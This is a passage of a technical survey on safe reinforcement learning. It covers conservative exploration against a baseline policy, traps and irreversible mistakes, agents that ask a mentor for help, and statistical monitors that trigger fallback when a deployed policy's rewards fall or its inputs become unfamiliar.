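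EpsMix meets the limit only on average over the coin toss, since the policy it picks may fall below 0.58. StepMix, the paper's main algorithm, combines the policies within each delivery by following the baseline for the first few steps and then switching to the learned policy. It finds the earliest switch whose lower bound still meets the limit, then adds just enough probability of switching one step sooner to bring the mixture's lower bound down to the limit. As data accumulate, the switch comes earlier in the delivery.

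The motivating example for the constraint is a robot that must not damage itself while learning to walk. But a limit on expected return doesn't prevent damage in any particular episode. A policy that usually scores 0.65 could still occasionally break the robot.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, the same starting state in every episode, and a known baseline policy, though not a known baseline score. For N episodes of H steps, StepMix's regret is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

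√(H³SAN) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ)

where Δ₀ is the gap between the baseline and the best policy. Only the first term grows with the number of episodes, and it is the best possible even without a constraint. The last term is the price of caution. When κ is small, halving it roughly quadruples this price.

Earlier work had shown that any algorithm under the weaker, cumulative constraint has a penalty of at least about H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)). Li and colleagues say their penalty matches this bound up to a constant. That is fair when κ is similar to Δ₀ or larger and the S/κ term is small. If κ is a tenth of Δ₀, the 1/κ² term alone is 11 times the lower bound, so it remains unclear how large the penalty must be under a strict limit on every episode.

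In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, neither algorithm broke the constraint in any of ten trials, and both converged to the best policy. An unconstrained learner broke it in the early episodes. In a separate comparison, OptPess-LP, an older safe algorithm, never moved away from the baseline. It satisfied its constraint throughout, but its regret grew by the same amount in every episode.

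### Constant regret against the baseline

A percentage limit lets the loss against the baseline grow with time. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a learner may be 500 points behind the baseline after 10,000 rounds and 5,000 behind after 100,000. Other researchers look for algorithms whose expected loss against the baseline stays constant or nearly constant over time. They study adversarial settings, where an action's rewards may follow almost any pattern instead of varying around a fixed average. Whether such algorithms exist depends on what the learner can observe.

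The easiest case is when the learner sees what every action would have earned, as an investor does from published stock prices. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents an algorithm for this case called COMPASS-Hedge. It divides control between the baseline and an ordinary learner, whose share is small at first. When the baseline has fallen far enough behind the best action, the algorithm starts a new phase and doubles the learner's share.

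Gains in earlier phases offset some of the possible loss in later ones. In phase k, the algorithm loses less than 2ᵏ⁻¹ points to the baseline, and if the phase ends with a doubling, it has gained at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2. For example, if the algorithm reaches the fourth phase, it gained at least −1, 0 and 2 points in the first three, for a total of at least 1. It can lose less than 8 in the fourth, so it is less than 7 points behind the baseline. In general, after k phases it is less than 2k − 1 points behind, and the number of phases grows only logarithmically.

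The algorithm also has to estimate how hard the task is, and it restarts whenever its estimate proves too low. This adds another logarithmic factor, so its expected regret against the baseline grows at most with (log T)² over T rounds. For long runs, this is much smaller than a fixed percentage of T. Against the best fixed action, the regret grows roughly with √T if the environment doesn't react too strongly to the algorithm's past choices. If the rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution with one best action, it grows only with a power of log T.

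The researchers tested COMPASS-Hedge on daily data for S&P 500 companies from 2015 to 2024, with an index fund as the baseline. It stayed close to the fund, while two versions of the ordinary learner fell well behind. It also closely tracked Nvidia, the best single stock in hindsight. The method worked on real prices in this test, but the test covers only one period, in which one stock did exceptionally well.

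A learner that sees only the rewards of its own choices faces a harder problem. In 2015 Tor Lattimore proved that if such a learner guarantees constant regret against one fixed action, its worst-case regret against the others must grow in proportion to T. To keep that guarantee, it has to play the fixed action almost all the time, so it can't find out whether another action has become better.

A baseline that varies its actions avoids this problem, because the learner collects information about all of them while following the baseline. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) assumes that the baseline chooses every action with probability at least p. The learner's expected loss relative to the baseline is then at most 1 point, and its worst-case regret grows roughly as √T/p.

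*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) reduces the second figure to √(T/p), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. With p = 0.01, the factor multiplying √T falls from 100 to 10. The algorithm also handles delayed rewards. For example, a website may learn days later whether a visitor bought anything, and until then a bad experiment can look harmless. The algorithm therefore requires stronger evidence against the baseline when delays are long. Where D is the sum of all delays, the expected loss against the baseline grows at most with log D, and the worst-case regret gains a term of about √(D/p).

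As with importance sampling, operators would first have to add randomness to a hand-written controller's choices, and the guarantee would then compare the learner with this altered baseline. If the randomness lowers the baseline's average score from 0.50 to 0.48 per round, a learner with zero regret against it scores 200 points less over 10,000 rounds than the original controller would have.

The experiment with Prudent-Banker used 50,000 rounds, 100 actions and a baseline that chose the best fixed action 90% of the time. The algorithm's loss against this baseline stayed bounded with and without delays. The baseline was already nearly the best fixed policy, so the experiment tested protection against doing worse than the baseline much more than the ability to improve on it.

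Many choices consist of several parts. If the results of the parts add up, the baseline needs to cover only each part, not every combination. Suppose a website shows two of three advertisements, and its baseline shows A and B half the time and B and C the other half. The baseline never shows A with C, but its records contain results for each advertisement, which are enough to estimate the result of showing that pair.

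Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, use this in DUET, an algorithm whose expected regret against the baseline grows at most logarithmically in T. Its worst-case regret against the best fixed choice is still about √T, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that without coverage, keeping the baseline regret logarithmic in every environment can force a regret of order T/log T against the best choice, which is almost as bad as not learning.

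### Fallback rounds that still teach

The data a learner collects during fallback affects how soon it can stop falling back. When Conservative UCB plays the baseline, it gains budget but learns nothing about the alternatives. CUCRL2 adds the baseline's data to its model of the environment, which can improve its predictions for other policies. A learner that compares two options in each round can play the baseline and explore an alternative at the same time.

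In a dueling bandit, the learner shows someone two items, such as two answers from a language model, and sees only which one the person prefers. If it falls back by showing the baseline's item twice, the person's choice is random and gives the learner no information. The learner would then stop learning while it is still too uncertain to explore.

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, pair the baseline's item with another promising item, chosen to make the comparison as informative as possible. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item available in that round. Their constraint counts only the better item in each pair. The better items' total score must always be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total, so any pair that includes the baseline's item is safe by this standard.

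The number of fallback rounds then has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the learner runs. The argument has three steps:

1. Every round earns a credit of at least αs toward the constraint, where s is the lowest score the baseline could have.
2. The learner also subtracts a charge for its uncertainty about the items it shows. Because fallback rounds are informative too, the total charge after t rounds is at most G(t)/4, where G(t) grows with √t × log t.
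3. The learner falls back only if its credits don't cover the charge, which requires 4αst < G(t). Since t grows faster than √t × log t, this eventually becomes impossible.

Ignoring the logarithm, the last possible fallback comes at a time proportional to 1/(αs)². Halving α therefore allows up to four times as many fallback rounds. For preferences that depend linearly on d features of an item, the total regret is, up to logarithms, at most

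d√T/m + Δd²/(mαs)²

where Δ is the largest amount by which the baseline's item can fall short of the best one. The constant m measures how strongly the chance of winning a comparison responds to a difference in quality, in the case where that response is weakest. The second term is the price of caution, and it doesn't grow with T.

Deb and colleagues also show that the safety test of an earlier conservative algorithm fails here if applied unchanged, because it needs a lower bound on the total value of the items shown. Comparisons show which item is better and by how much, but not how good the two are overall, so the bound may never become tight. In one of their examples, the regret grows in proportion to T even though the learner is given the baseline's exact values.

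They tested their method on 50 simulated tasks of 10,000 rounds, with 50 items per round and α = 0.05. An unconstrained learner's total score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative version's score never fell below 99%, but it had 39% more regret than the unconstrained learner. Always choosing the baseline's item produced 3.5 times as much regret as the conservative version. With more general preferences and α = 0.02, the conservative version had 2.69 times the unconstrained learner's regret.

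The proofs don't cover these results because the researchers tuned the algorithms' confidence margins, setting them to 5% of the theoretical width in the first experiment. The constraint is also lenient toward the second item. By this measure, a person who sees one good and one bad answer in every round is as well protected as one who sees two good answers.

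## Fallback when mistakes cannot be undone

The conservative methods in the previous section let a learner try an unknown action once it has accumulated enough reward to offset the worst possible result. If the robot might fall off a bridge onto someone, the loss has no limit, so no number of safe deliveries can offset it.

Past records give limited evidence of safety when a single failure can do great harm. Suppose the robot has crossed the bridge 1,000 times without a fall. At 95% confidence, this rules out only fall rates above about 0.3%. If a fall loses 10,000 points, a rate just below that would lose about 30 points per crossing on average, while a perfect delivery earns 1. If the penalty for a fall has no limit, the crossings give no lower bound on the expected return.

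### Traps

A mistake can also be permanent without causing a huge loss at any one moment. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives a simple example with two actions. One earns 1 point per step for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the other leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles.

The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in when it makes its first choice. If it picks the first action with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in one environment and p in the other. One of these probabilities is at least ½, so over T steps the agent's expected regret is about T/2 or more in at least one environment.

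Most regret guarantees, like those in the previous section, avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the environment resets or has no traps. Others judge the agent only against what it could still achieve from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent in a trap then counts as successful, because no other action would do better there.

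Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that, in every computable environment, eventually perform as well as possible from their current position. An action such an agent has given up on might have become the best one, so the agent has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that unless the environment offers nearly perfect rewards forever, every event eventually either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or left unable to cause its own destruction. For a capable agent in the real world, the second outcome would mean losing much of its power to act. The theorem doesn't specify when this will happen, but it shows that more exploration isn't a general solution to an agent's ignorance.

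Sometimes a person can undo the mistake. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) considers a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and needs someone to put it back. The paper's method, PAINT, learns to avoid irreversible states, which the robot cannot recover from by itself, and to ask for help when it is stuck. Every state that follows an irreversible one is irreversible too, so a person can find the first one in a run by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining stretch. This takes about 17 checks for a run of 100,000 steps. On simulated object-handling tasks, PAINT needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. But it learns which states are irreversible partly by getting stuck in them, so it needs someone who can undo its mistakes.

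### Two limits on learning by trial

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with no one to help it. In each round, the agent sees a situation described by n numbers and either runs its existing policy ("commits") or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0, while committing scores at most 1 and has no lower limit. Here the existing policy is the one in doubt, and abstaining is the safe default.

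The agent learns nothing when it abstains, but it knows in advance that the policy's expected score is positive in one familiar situation, the origin, and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The expected score at distance d from the origin is therefore above −Ld.

The first result is that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Suppose the robot's policy scores 1 minus the distance, where distance measures how far the wind is from the conditions in training. The argument then runs as follows:

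1. The distance is 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on.
2. Abstaining would score 0, so committing at these distances loses 1, 3, 7 and so on.
3. The expected loss is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ⅛ × 7 + …, which is ½ + ¾ + ⅞ + …
4. Every term is at least ½, so the sum is infinite. Regret in later rounds can't be negative, so nothing offsets it.

The same proof works for any distribution of situations with infinite average distance. It also covers agents that first abstain for a fixed number of rounds, or that commit in the first round with some fixed probability. Many standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once, so the result applies to them. If the average distance is finite, one blind trial has a finite expected loss, so this argument does not rule it out.

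The second result is that caution can't always protect the agent. Suppose all T situations lie at distance T from the origin, and the agent is equally likely to be in a good world or a bad one. The policy scores 1 everywhere in the good world, but scores 1 − LT at distance T in the bad world.

1. Until the agent commits, it sees only zeros, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. Let p be the probability that it ever commits.
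2. If it commits, there is a 50% chance that it is in the bad world, where that one round loses LT − 1.
3. If it never commits, there is a 50% chance that it is in the good world, where it misses T points.
4. Its average regret over the two worlds is therefore at least p × (LT − 1)/2 + (1 − p) × T/2.

Whatever p is, the average regret is at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2, which is 499.5 when L = 1 and T = 1,000. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret here, meaning regret per round that shrinks toward zero as T grows. A single trial would reveal which world the agent is in, but the agent can lose as much from the trial as it would gain from knowing the answer.

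This construction moves the situations farther away as the run gets longer. If their distribution stays fixed, the agent can do better.

### Committing inside a trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only where it can limit the damage. For a run of T rounds, it works as follows:

1. Draw a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin, and divide it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
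2. Abstain in every situation outside the region.
3. Inside the region, commit and keep an average score for each cube.
4. Add two margins to that average, one for noise and one for variation within the cube. If the total is still below zero, abstain in that cube from then on.

Inside the region, the agent keeps using the policy until the data show that it does harm, which reverses the burden of proof in the deployment test. This risk is acceptable because the possible harm is limited. With T = 500,000 and L = 1, the radius is about 13, so a trial loses at most about 13 points on average, which is little over such a long run.

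Up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × Pr(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the scores. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second covers the rewards the agent misses by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution, the probability in the second term shrinks to zero as T grows, so the regret is sublinear.

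The first term's average per round may shrink very slowly. Ignoring logarithms, halving it takes 2^(n+2) times as many rounds when n numbers describe the situation, which is 8 times as many for n = 1 and 4,096 for n = 10. Even with n = 1, L + σ² = 1 and no hidden constant, the first term exceeds T, the most an agent that always abstained could lose, until about 25 million rounds. The theorem shows that cautious learning is possible, but it guarantees little for runs of ordinary length.

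The algorithm did much better than this in simulations where a single number described each situation and runs lasted up to 500,000 rounds. Liaw and Plaut compared it with always committing, always abstaining and a standard bandit algorithm. When situations far from the origin were rare, the standard algorithm also did well, even if the policy was harmful there. When they were common and the policy was harmful there, the standard algorithm had very large regret, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. The simulations were simple and met the theorem's assumptions, so they don't show how well the method would work on a real robot.

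Caution can also permanently prevent the agent from using a policy that works. In the simulations with common extremes, about 5% of situations lay outside a radius of 13. The agent abstained in all of them, even when the policy worked perfectly there, because the region doesn't grow in response to good results.

The smoothness assumption is the most likely to fail. If ice 10 centimeters thick holds the robot and ice 9 centimeters thick breaks, a small change in the situation causes a sudden drop in the score, and success on thicker ice is little help in predicting the danger on thinner ice. The algorithm also needs to know L and the noise level in advance. In the model, whether a loss is ruinous depends on the length of the run. A loss of 1,000 points ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but not one of a million, so the model doesn't describe a permanent trap.

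### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor in any round what the mentor would do, so the agent can learn about an action before trying it. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The researchers therefore want the total gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of survival to shrink to zero, along with the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

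The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but a worse mentor gives a weaker guarantee. The agent never sees the payoffs. It relies on an assumption called local generalization, under which copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this help, the agent can't always reach both goals. Suppose situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and a coin toss decides which. The mentor always knows the safe one, so it is certain to survive. In a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It must guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. With L = 1, local generalization allows each wrong choice an average risk of 1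 in 40,000, which leaves the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in some environments if the share of steps on which it asks a mentor for help shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. Their proof divides the inputs into more sections for longer runs, and it requires that the mentor's behavior can be arbitrarily complicated.

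Both goals become possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of policies that use the ford when the water is below some cutoff and the bridge when it is above has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff gives "bridge" at a low level and "ford" at a higher one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations aren't too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary picks the situations freely, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

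The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and occasionally asks the mentor for help at random to update the weights. In each round, it picks a policy according to the weights. The agent takes the action that policy proposes if the mentor has chosen the same action in a close enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and requiring a close enough situation limits the risk of each one.

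If each situation is described by one number, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent would make roughly 100 mistakes in a million rounds, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of 1%. It would ask the mentor roughly 100,000 questions. With ten numbers, the bound on questions rises to roughly 720,000, so the mentor would answer in most rounds.

The 2025 extension covers tasks where actions change later states and nothing resets. It compares the agent's whole path with the path the mentor would have taken from the same start, so an agent that enters a trap keeps losing points while it stays there. Local generalization now means that copying the mentor's action from a similar state only slightly changes the probabilities of the next state. A deviation loses at most one point in each remaining step, so the total regret is at most about T times the total risk of deviating.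 If that risk shrinks to zero as T grows, the regret is sublinear in T.

Both the regret and the number of questions then grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers per state, the exponent is 21/22, so the growth is barely sublinear. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge both this and their agent's need for a perfect measure of how familiar a state is. The agent uses only the mentor's answers, not rewards, and the theorem guarantees only that it will perform nearly as well as the mentor. In a fallback scheme, the agent's main benefit would be to save the mentor's time.

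### Learning more than the advisor knows

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning can do better than its advisor. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is correct. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that destroy long-run value and must take an optimal action with probability above some ε. An advisor that acts optimally only 1% of the time can therefore be good enough, provided its other actions never destroy long-run value.

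The agent picks a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates the step to the advisor and observes its action. In the example with two swapped actions, one delegation is enough, because the action the advisor takes can't be the trap, which rules out one of the two environments.

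Each delegation gives the agent some minimum amount of information on average, and the total it can learn is limited, so the number of delegations is limited too. If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its regret against the best possible policy grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). For H = 10,000, these factors are 1,000 and 10.

The number of hypotheses matters much more. The worst-case regret bound also grows with about the 3/2 power of that number, so with ten hypotheses the bound is uninformative until H exceeds roughly a million. The agent drops hypotheses once they become very unlikely. This keeps it from delegating forever because of remote possibilities, but there is a small chance that it drops the correct hypothesis and enters a trap.

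*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose list of possible worlds can be infinite. The agent takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, then chooses the policy that does best in its worst case across those worlds. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation, and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

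That alone wouldn't rule out a trap, but a second theorem shows that, with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event from a broad class, even one its designers never thought to forbid. The theorem assumes that the true world is on the list, and the calculation is intractable in general, so a practical system could only approximate this agent.

Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to let the mentor act instead of only vetoing the agent's plans. A person may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have carried out themselves.

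### What each assumption buys

| Assumption | What it makes possible | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default | The agent can wait when it knows too little | No action is safe, as when a car can't simply stop in fast traffic |
| Smooth rewards | Familiar situations limit the harm in nearby ones | A small change causes a sudden drop |
| Mentor | The agent can learn about an action without trying it | Nobody can answer in time, or the mentor also enters traps |
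| Prior data | The agent starts with a familiar region and fewer questions | The records leave out the conditions it now faces |

A safe default is enough to prevent harm, but the agent may never learn when to stop using it. Smooth rewards help only if the policy is already known to work in at least one situation, and that knowledge usually comes from prior data.

Such data could also let the robot ask a mentor far fewer questions. According to Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper, an initial dataset would remove the need to cover the whole range of states with questions. If the baseline is safe enough to act as the mentor, the robot's operators already have such a dataset. Each recorded delivery shows what the baseline did in the states along the way, so the robot would need to ask only in states unlike any in the records.

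## Detecting trouble after deployment

A deployment test compares two policies under the conditions that produced its data, and those conditions can change. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes several such changes in the plants that cool large buildings. Minerals, dust and corrosion build up in a chiller over months or years and make it less efficient, and its efficiency jumps when someone cleans it. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump when an engineer recalibrates them. Demand for cooling shifts with the number of people in the building.

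While the learned policy is in control, the null hypothesis is that it is still sound, and operators return to the baseline only when a monitor raises an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of episodes between a real change and the alarm.

### False alarms and delay

In the earlier example, worn wheels lower the learned policy's average score from 0.65 to 0.55, below the baseline's 0.60. A standard way to detect such a drop is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each delivery, the operators add 0.60 minus the score to a running total and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Before the wheels wear down, the total tends to fall by 0.05 per delivery, so it stays near zero. Afterward, it tends to rise by 0.05 per delivery, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold.

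If scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.35, the threshold has these effects:

| Alarm threshold | Average deliveries between false alarms | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100 | 27 deliveries |
| 4.3 | 1,000 | 70 deliveries |
| 7.0 | 10,000 | 123 deliveries |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 50 deliveries to the delay, which is worthwhile for this robot. A delay of 123 deliveries loses about 6 points compared with falling back immediately. A false alarm loses 0.05 points on every delivery until the learned policy gets control back, or 25 points if that takes 500 deliveries. Keeping the delay short would matter much more if worn wheels could send the robot into traffic.

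Too many false alarms make a monitor useless. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) compares monitors that predict whether a walking robot is about to fall. One raised an alarm in more than 86% of harmless states, so it would have interrupted the robot constantly.

### A test for falling rewards

The running total above uses one score per delivery. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) shows how much a monitor can gain by examining the rewards within each episode. Rewards at different times in an episode are correlated, and some vary far more than others. In an ordinary average, the noisiest time steps can hide a drop in reward at the steadier ones.

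Suppose an episode has two independent rewards, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 100, and both fall by the same amount on average. Adding them doubles the fall but gives a variance of 101, so detecting the fall from the sum takes about 25 times as many episodes as detecting it from the steadier reward alone. The same effect appeared in experiments on a simulated running task, where standard tests sometimes detected a change more often from the first 100 time steps than from ten full episodes of 1,000 steps each.

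Greenberg and Mannor's statistic is a weighted sum of the recent rewards X:

s = W · X, where W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards, which the operators estimate from reference episodes recorded while the policy was working well, and 1 is a vector of ones. The weight of a time step is therefore the sum of its row in the inverse of Σ. In the example, the noisy reward gets a hundredth of the weight of the steady one. Two rewards that nearly always move together each get about half the weight of an independent one.

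The monitor raises an alarm when s is too low, and it can do so partway through an episode. If the rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has more power. If the rewards are not normally distributed, the test is still at least as powerful as one based on a simple average when the number of episodes is large.

The monitor tests again and again on overlapping data, so the threshold has to allow for repetition. The researchers set it with a bootstrap that resamples whole episodes, which preserves the correlations within them:

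1. Draw reference episodes at random, with replacement, and join them into an imaginary run in which nothing goes wrong.
2. Carry out every test that the monitor would make during that run, and record the lowest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Set the threshold so that the lowest p-value falls below it in 5% of the imaginary runs.

On the running task, a run lasts 50 episodes. The monitor tests 40 times per episode and looks back over both 5 and 50 episodes, which makes 4,000 tests. A Bonferroni correction would demand a p-value of about 0.00001 from each, but the bootstrap can be less strict because it accounts for the overlap. False alarms in the experiments stayed close to 5% per run. In a long deployment, that still means about one false alarm every 1,000 episodes. (The e-processes described earlier can instead limit the chance of ever raising one.)

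Greenberg and Mannor trained agents to balance a pendulum, run as a two-dimensional cheetah and walk as a humanoid. They then changed conditions such as gravity, mass and the penalty for using the motors, and ran each monitor 100 times per change. The new tests detected every increase in the motor penalty in every run, usually within a few episodes. A simple average, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which checks for any change in a set of averages, seldom detected these increases. On the pendulum task, the simple average missed even a tripling of the penalty. Some changes take longer to detect. In one case from Greenberg and Mannor's slides, *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic RL* (2021), their best all-round test has a 40% chance of detecting the drop in rewards within 10,000 time steps, or ten episodes of the running task.

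The weighting can also backfire. With a longer pendulum, total reward fell but the most heavily weighted rewards rose slightly, so the weighted test missed the decline. The most dependable test was a mixed one, which runs the simple average, Hotelling's test and a version of the weighted test in parallel. With a shorter pendulum, the weighted test could raise the alarm when the average reward had gone up. Greenberg and Mannor value this as an early warning, but in a fallback scheme it could take control away from a policy that is doing better than before.

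Greenberg suggests that after an alarm a human driver might take over a car, or a doctor might see a patient. But the alarm doesn't show that the fallback would do better, because the test compares the policy only with its own past performance. If snow lowers the performance of the robot's learned policy from 0.65 to 0.55 and that of its baseline from 0.60 to 0.50, switching to the baseline would lower performance further, from 0.55 to 0.50. To decide whether to switch, the operators also need recent results from the baseline.

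### Switching on unfamiliar inputs

A reward monitor can act only after the policy has lost some reward. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) looks for earlier signals in video streaming, where an algorithm picks the resolution of each four-second piece. A higher resolution looks better, but playback stops if the connection can't keep up. The learned policy was a neural network called Pensieve, and the default was a simple rule called Buffer-Based.

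The researchers compared three signals for switching to the default:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A classifier judges whether recent connection speeds resemble those in the training data. Three unfamiliar results in a row trigger the switch.
- **Disagreement between value estimates.** Five networks, which differ only in their random starting weights, predict the future reward of the same policy.
- **Disagreement between policies.** Five separately trained versions of Pensieve each propose probabilities for the next action.

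For both kinds of disagreement, the system discards the two outputs farthest from the average and measures how far apart the other three are. It switches to the default policy when the variance of this measure over five time steps repeatedly exceeds a threshold. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose thresholds that gave all three versions the same performance on familiar networks.

The experiments used six datasets, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four synthetic, which gave six tests on familiar networks and 30 on unfamiliar ones. Pensieve beat the default in all six familiar tests. The versions with a fallback scored between Pensieve and the default because they sometimes switched to the default unnecessarily. On unfamiliar networks, Pensieve usually did worse than the default and sometimes worse than choosing resolutions at random. When its training data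 came from Belgium or from one of the synthetic datasets, it did worse than the default in nine out of ten unfamiliar tests.

Rotman and colleagues scored the tests on unfamiliar networks on a scale where random choice gets 0 and the default gets 1. All three signals raised Pensieve's average, median and worst scores. But with disagreement between policies, the average was still below 0, and the worst score was far lower than with the other two signals. Detecting unfamiliar inputs gave the best average and the best worst case. Disagreement between value estimates gave the highest single score, probably because this signal could leave Pensieve in control on unfamiliar networks that Pensieve handled well.

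The researchers think the result was poor because separately trained agents can learn different but equally good policies. The agents' choices differ even on familiar networks, so calibration sets a high threshold and the system misses real trouble. The value networks all evaluate the same policy, so their estimates are less likely to differ. The novelty detection classifier was also much faster to train, taking under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight for each agent.

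None of these signals measures performance. The robot's first snowfall looks unfamiliar even if the policy handles snow well, and worn wheels can lower its scores on streets that look familiar. A 5% false-alarm rate for novelty means that the monitor flags 5% of familiar cases as unfamiliar, but it doesn't limit how often switching to the default makes performance worse. Novelty worked in the streaming study because Pensieve usually performed worse than the default on unfamiliar networks, and operators would have to check whether the same is true of their own task.

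The same caution applies to checks before deployment. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) measure disagreement between value estimates on a small dataset from the place where a robot will work. If the disagreement is too high, they train the policy on a wider range of simulated conditions and check again. Low disagreement suggests that the training covered conditions like those in the dataset, but it doesn't show that the policy beats a baseline.

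*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) bases the decision more directly on performance. Its method, REGUARD, searches for network conditions in which a controller such as Pensieve performs much worse than a reference policy. It turns these comparisons into simple rules for when to trust the controller and when to apply a limited correction. The rules can protect only against the kinds of failure the search finds.

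In robots, erratic movement or a lack of progress on the task can also signal trouble. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines monitors for both and needs no recorded failures to train them. Together, they allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than any single monitor.

### Giving control back

The streaming study has no rule for returning to Pensieve. The simplest rule is to latch the fallback, so the baseline stays in control until a person restores the learned policy. After a false alarm, the robot loses 0.05 per delivery until someone acts.

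Returning automatically after a fixed wait has the opposite problem, because the robot may keep going back to a learned policy that is still worse than the baseline. Suppose the wheels stay worn, the monitor takes 70 deliveries to raise an alarm each time, and the robot tries the learned policy again after every 100 baseline deliveries. It would make 70 of every 170 deliveries, or 41%, under the learned policy. If the wait doubled after each alarm, that share would be about 5% over 10,000 deliveries.

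Operators could instead require the learned policy to pass a new test, but a policy that is switched off produces no new results. If the robot used it for 5% of deliveries, collecting 619 trials would take more than 12,000 deliveries. Off-policy evaluation can use the baseline's records to estimate the learned policy's performance if the baseline varies its actions enough. Operators could also record what the learned policy would have done at each step, but they wouldn't see the results. Each new test also needs its own share of δ.

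A novelty signal avoids part of this problem. The operators can measure the weather or the connection speed whichever policy is in control, so they can see when conditions become familiar again.

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for learning programs on cloud servers that automatically falls back to a default and later returns to the learned policy. One of these programs, SmartOverclock, sets processor speed every second. Running processors above their normal speed helps some customers' work but only wastes power on the rest. If the extra speed has earned too little reward over the last ten seconds, the program overrides the learned policy and uses the normal speed. It keeps learning during the override and still picks a random speed 10% of the time. Those trials provide data on other speeds, so the program can detect when the learned policy has become useful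 again.

Another safeguard turns off the extra speed when the 90th percentile of an activity measure over the last 100 seconds drops below a threshold. It therefore triggers after about 90 seconds of low activity and ends after about 10 seconds of higher activity. In one simulated failure, power use rose by 18% with the safeguards and by 268% without them. Random trials are acceptable here because a bad one wastes power for only a second, but they would be much harder to justify for a policy that doses patients.

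*Back on Track* (2026) uses a brief fallback. A monitor estimates whether a robot will still make progress under its usual policy. If the robot seems unlikely to, a planner uses a learned world model to find a short correction, carries it out and returns control to the usual policy. This suits a robot that has got into an awkward position, but it can't repair a lasting fault such as worn wheels.

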